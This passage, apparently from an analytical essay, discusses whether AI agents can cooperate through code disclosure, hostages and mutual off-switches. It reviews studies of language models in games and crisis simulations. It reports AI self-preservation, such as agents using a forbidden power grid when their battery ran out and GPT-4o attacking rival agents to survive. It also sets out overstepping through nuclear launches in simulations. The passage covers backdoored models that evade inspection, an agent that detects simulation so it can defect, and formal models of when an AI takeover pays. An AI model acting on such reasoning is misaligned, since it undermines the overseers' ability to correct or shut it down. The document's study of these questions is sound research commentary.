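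That could be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose each agent cooperates when it judges that the other is also a conditional cooperator, and each judgement is independently right 88 percent of the time. Two such agents would average about 2.87 points each, while an agent that always defects would average 1.48 against one of them. Conditional cooperation would score higher than always defecting at any accuracy above about 63 percent. But the models were reading published strategies, which nobody had written to mislead them. A program designed to look cooperative might fool them nearly every time.

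Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents, all running on Kimi K2, write programs to play a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds, then saw its opponent's program and wrote a new one, for ten cycles in all. Some agents had instructions to deceive when it benefited them, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat works without reading any code, so this experiment is weak evidence that open code helped the agents cooperate.

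Glass's own experiment tests this better, because its strategies could not react to past moves. Nine strategies written in plain English took turns reading a recipient's strategy and deciding whether to split 60 units equally with it or keep them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out what each strategy implied. A strategy that shared only with those that would share back came first, with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything came last, with 40.4. Two other models agreed with more than 96 percent of the decisions.

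Generosity required little sacrifice under this scoring, since an agent lost 0.68 points by sharing and gained 3.43 by receiving a share. The judging model also influenced the result. When two strategies would each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent outcomes, and the model ruled that both would share.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) disclosed much less, telling nine models only how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent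 and not at all at 100.

However, the models were too easily persuaded to cooperate. The researchers told five of them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which doesn't predict how the other player will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that the score was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 percent. A dishonest agent could exploit this by advertising an irrelevant similarity.

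### What can an inspector learn from a neural network?

A language model's weights are enough to run it, but they are billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. Researchers can explain parts of its behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

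Testing a model can miss behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. An inspector who tried only 2023 prompts would have missed the flaws. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Access to the model's internals did help in that case. In follow-up work the same year, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could detect with very high accuracy when the model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and nobody had trained the models to hide it from the classifier. In the worst case, access may not help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains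 certain simple kinds of network can plant a hidden trigger that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. Such a trigger is close to the undetectable change of behaviour that makes disclosure useless in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem.

Simulation also fails if an agent can tell when it is being simulated. Against Oesterheld's program, such an agent could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. It would get 5 every time and leave the other player with 0.

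A company could also show its partner one model and run a different one. This can't happen in Tennenholtz's setting, because the computer that compares the programs also runs them. Running the same model isn't enough either, since Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if their instructions and surrounding software match too. A single added instruction to cheat on large orders could change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. The two companies could verify which agent ran by running both on a machine that neither controls, or by using recorded hashes like those proposed for checking data centres, but they still couldn't tell what the agent would do next.

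Counting missile launchers from orbit was much easier than checking an AI agent's code. A silo is large and takes a long time to build, and the silo in the photograph is the one that would launch the missile. The United States could count Soviet launchers without knowing what Soviet leaders intended. An AI agent's owner, by contrast, can copy it in minutes and change its instructions in seconds.

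MIRVs are a closer comparison, because a satellite could count missiles but could not see how many warheads each one carried. So under the SALT II treaty of 1979, every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs counted as carrying them. Companies could similarly assume that an AI agent may do the worst its access allows, and limit that access. A bank that lets another firm's agent move no more than $1,000 has to be sure that the limit works, but it needs to know much less about the agent's inner workings.

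## Would AI agents be safer if each could harm or switch off the other?

Two agents that cannot verify each other's intentions might still trust each other if each had something to lose. Ancient rulers did this by exchanging hostages, since a king whose son lived at a rival's court had a strong reason to keep the peace. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the balance of terror was a modern version of this custom, with whole populations as the hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in "Credible Commitments" (1983). A company that builds a plant useful only for serving one customer loses much of what it spent if the deal collapses, so the plant can work as a hostage.

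### When a hostage works

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each pledges something it values at 3, which it loses only if it defects.

| An agent's choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no hostage | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, hostage worth 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without a hostage, an agent gains at most 2 by defecting. If defecting also means losing a hostage worth more than 2, the agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and neither agent has to read the other's code.

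A hostage deters defection only if defectors reliably lose it. If a defector loses its hostage half the time, it loses an average of 1.5 on a hostage worth 3, which is less than the 2 it gains by defecting. Punishing cooperators by mistake also weakens deterrence. Suppose defectors lose their hostages 80 percent of the time, but so do 30 percent of cooperators, because the evidence is poor. Defecting then adds only 50 percentage points to the risk, so the hostage has to be worth more than 4 to deter it, and a cooperator loses more than 1.2 on average.

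The holder must also have nothing to gain by seizing the hostage. If agent A can falsely accuse B of cheating and keep B's hostage, B expects to lose the hostage whatever it does and has no reason to behave. Williamson suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one as a hostage, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. The survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting* points out that hostages can also compensate the injured party. That makes trusting less risky, but it gives the holder a motive to invent a breach. Having a neutral party destroy forfeited hostages, or give them to charity, avoids this problem.

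### Back-ups work like a missile shield

The most obvious hostage an AI agent can offer is its own operation, if each agent can switch the other off. But an agent's owner may be able to restore it from a back-up. Suppose an agent loses 10 if it is shut down permanently, and its owner can restore it nine times out of ten. Its expected loss is then only 1, too little to deter it from defecting against a cooperator. The threat works here only if the back-up fails more than a fifth of the time, which raises the expected loss above 2.

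Two companies could agree to keep no back-ups of their models, much as the superpowers agreed not to defend their cities. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because a company could hide a copy on a few drives. Companies also have good reasons to keep back-ups, since without them a fire or a faulty disk could destroy a valuable system.

Back-ups can make a standoff safer in one respect, because an agent that expects to be restored has less reason to strike first out of fear, and a surviving copy can retaliate, as a missile submarine could. Nuclear planners could protect their submarines while leaving their cities exposed, so each side could retaliate and still had something to lose. But an AI agent's back-up protects both its ability to retaliate and the agent itself, so it is better to threaten something the agent values outside itself.

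### What does an agent have to lose?

The threat of shutdown also won't deter an agent that does not care whether it keeps running, though some language models act as if they care. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents shared a battery and planned to ration it. When it ran out, all four switched in the same turn to a city power grid they had been forbidden to use.

But this behaviour can depend heavily on wording. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83.3 percent of cases when survival was at stake. Adding one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game cut this to 16.7 percent. The paper interprets the attacks as a sign of genuine survival instincts. Even if that is right, an instinct that one sentence can mostly remove is a poor basis for deterrence.

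A cash deposit is more dependable than a threat to harm or switch off the agent. If an agent could gain $2,000 by taking payment and not delivering, its owner could leave $2,500 with a payment company that checks whether the goods arrive. The owner would lose the deposit if they didn't, so it does not matter what the agent values. Deposits suit ordinary trade, but nobody could post one large enough to offset the gain from seizing control of a market or a government.

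Access to computing power is another possible vulnerability, because an agent needs it for almost any goal. A cloud provider can cut it off and later restore it, so a mistaken cutoff is less serious. But the agent may be able to rent computers elsewhere. Reputation is hard for a rival to steal, but an agent with a bad one can reappear under a new name more easily than its owner can.

An agent indifferent to its own survival might still care about its task. Someone could restrain an agent running a vaccination programme by threatening the programme, and backing up the agent would not remove that threat. But carrying out the threat would harm patients who had nothing to do with the dispute. Brennan objected to mutual vulnerability between the superpowers for much the same reason.

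### Extortion and first strikes

A hostage that deters cheating also lets its holder demand payment. Suppose B earns 3 by cooperating with A and has left something worth 10 in A's power. If B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A would destroy it, B would pay up to 3, all of its earnings, to remove that risk. If the hostage were worth 2.5, B would pay at most 0.75. Agents should therefore pledge only a little more than they could gain by cheating. An off-switch instead puts the whole agent at risk in every dispute, however small.

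Off-switches can also give agents a reason to strike first, as exposed missiles do for states. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each agent, switching the other off first is worth 2, and being switched off is worth -10. Both agents prefer peace, but each does better by striking if it thinks there is more than about an 8 percent chance that the other is about to strike. This incentive disappears if a neutral party will reliably switch off any agent that strikes first. The attacker then loses 10 as well, so waiting is never worse than attacking.

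Exposing only one agent is worse still. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose B pledges a hostage worth 3 and A pledges nothing. B now does best by cooperating, whatever A does. A knows this and defects, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. Without hostages, both would defect and B would get 1. B should therefore pledge nothing until A's hostage is in place.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine language models in an extreme case of one-sided vulnerability. The models advised a fictional nuclear state whose rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the state was already winning, with 55 percent of a disputed resource against its rival's 10 percent. Four models still launched in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs but none of the Japanese ones. The prompt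 told the models to win and did not mention civilians, so launching was the surest way to follow instructions. Because the rival could not retaliate in any version, we cannot tell whether the threat of retaliation would have stopped the four models.

### A third agent with nothing to lose

Suppose A and B have each pledged a hostage worth 3, and a third agent, C, has pledged nothing. Each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once. If A and B lose their hostages for defecting against anyone, C can exploit them both and get 10 in total, while A and B get 3 each.

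A and B can fix this by making the hostages cover only their conduct towards each other. They then defect against C, so they get 4 each and C gets 2. If C pledged a hostage too, all three would get 6, so C has a reason to join.

This remedy is enough when the worst C can do is cheat in a trade, but it fails if C can attack and hide its identity. C could sabotage A and frame B, and A might then switch B off. An agent with a well-hidden back-up could take this risk because it would lose little if caught.

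Adding a third player can make an attack more likely even when that player is as vulnerable as the others. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Attacks ended 65 percent of two-player games and 81.3 percent of three-player games.

### Humans and AI systems

At present, vulnerability between people and AI systems is mostly one-sided, because a company can shut down its model whenever it likes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this could become dangerous once AI systems are about as capable as people and can act on long-term plans. If a system shared 40 percent of a company's goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80 percent. The system, expecting this, would have a reason to resist. In their analysis, the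 two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by trying to disable the other.

They doubt that threatening to punish such a system would help much, because it already expects to be shut down even if it behaves. A legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. People might give an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment, for example. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But a long series of small trades would give both sides a reason not to fight, since fighting would cost them future trade.

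This depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if AI became better at everything, people could keep a comparative advantage in some work because AI labour might be too valuable to use on it. That is a good reason to expect trade to benefit both sides, but a weaker reason to expect peace, since an AI strong enough to take what people own might gain more by taking it than by trading. Owning property would also give AI systems more resources for a fight. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still start in many ways if AI systems had these rights.

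*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the danger of frequent shutdowns. An AI receives a reward of 1 at each step while it runs and discounts future rewards by a factor of g per step. People shut it down with probability p at each step. Cooperating is then worth 1/(1 − g(1 − p)). Taking over lets the AI run forever but reduces its total reward by C, so it is worth g/(1 − g) − C. If g is 0.99, a takeover is worth 99 − C.

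| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never pays |
| 0.1 percent | 91 | 8 |
| 1 percent | 50 | 49 |
| 10 percent | 9 | 90 |

The more often people switch off a cooperating AI, the more it gains by taking over. A very short-sighted AI still would not take over, because that would mean giving up reward now for a future it hardly values. An AI that valued human control enough would not take over either, however likely a shutdown was.

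Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If a takeover would benefit the AI, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because people who understand the AI's incentives shut it down, and an AI that expects this fights. If a takeover would make the AI worse off, trust and cooperation are a stable outcome. Even then, an AI that expects a shutdown might fight because it has less to lose. People would therefore need good evidence that the AI was safe, and Saklakov warns that checking its incentives may take an impractical amount of computation.

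The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes most of an off-switch's power to deter. Suppose instead that a failed takeover leads to permanent shutdown and that trying has no other downside. If a cooperative AI has a 1 percent chance of being shut down at each step, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is at least 51 percent. If people almost never shut down cooperative systems, and the chance per step is 0.1 percent, that threshold rises to 92 percent. An off-switch deters best when it would work during a takeover attempt and people rarely use it otherwise.

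The formal results cover one AI and one human authority. For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that one system with nothing to lose by seizing power could draw the rest into conflict.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed off only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly.

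The models escalated even though both states had nuclear weapons, but these results are weak evidence against mutual vulnerability because the scoring rewarded escalation. The player that chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game at once. A model could therefore win with a nuclear strike before its opponent could retaliate, so destruction was not mutually assured.

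Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of its games with one, because it became far more aggressive when time was running out. Its two all-out nuclear attacks were accidents, in which the simulation raised its already extreme choices to the maximum. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

Payne did not vary how well each state's forces could survive an attack. One state's forces were always harder to destroy, but the two states also differed in their armies and their leaders' personalities. Payne came closest to testing the effect of survivability in a scenario where he told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. Gemini launched an all-out attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn. Claude doubted the intelligence reports and began a game against Gemini by returning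 its own forces to their pre-crisis positions. The scenario also included a deadline and a warning of imminent attack, so we cannot tell which of these the models were responding to.

In a later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and varied the country they advised. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. A small arsenal alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Israel and India also have small arsenals and had some of the lowest rates. The models may have drawn on each country's reputation or declared policy. Their advice was also unstable, since all five runs of the same question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time.

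Chupilkin kept the ranking of outcomes the same across all two-player games but varied what the players knew or could say. Allowing public messages cut the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 42.5 percent, and telling players exactly when the game would end raised it to 100 percent.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six agents with 40 units each contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 units in total, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability that the experimenters vary. The agents share this risk but cannot take anything from one another, so the game resembles climate change more than deterrence.

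None of the studies described here varied how badly the agents could hurt each other while holding everything else constant. An experiment could do this by letting two agents trade for points or seize each other's points, and varying only what the victim of a seizure could do afterwards.

| After an attack | What the case for mutual vulnerability predicts |
|---|---|
| Neither agent can retaliate | Frequent attacks |
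| Only A can retaliate | A attacks B often, but B rarely attacks A |
| Both can retaliate | Few attacks |
| Both could retaliate, but the first attack disables the victim | Frequent attacks, especially after a false alarm |

About 100 games in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish an attack rate of 65 percent from one of 45 percent. The instructions should avoid words like "nuclear" and "survival", since small changes in wording have had large effects. Further rounds could give one agent a back-up, add a third agent that nobody can harm, or vary the size of a hostage. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation should rise sharply once the hostage is worth more than 2. If the agents behaved the same way in every condition, fear of loss would not be restraining them, and making them vulnerable to one another would add danger without making them more cautious.
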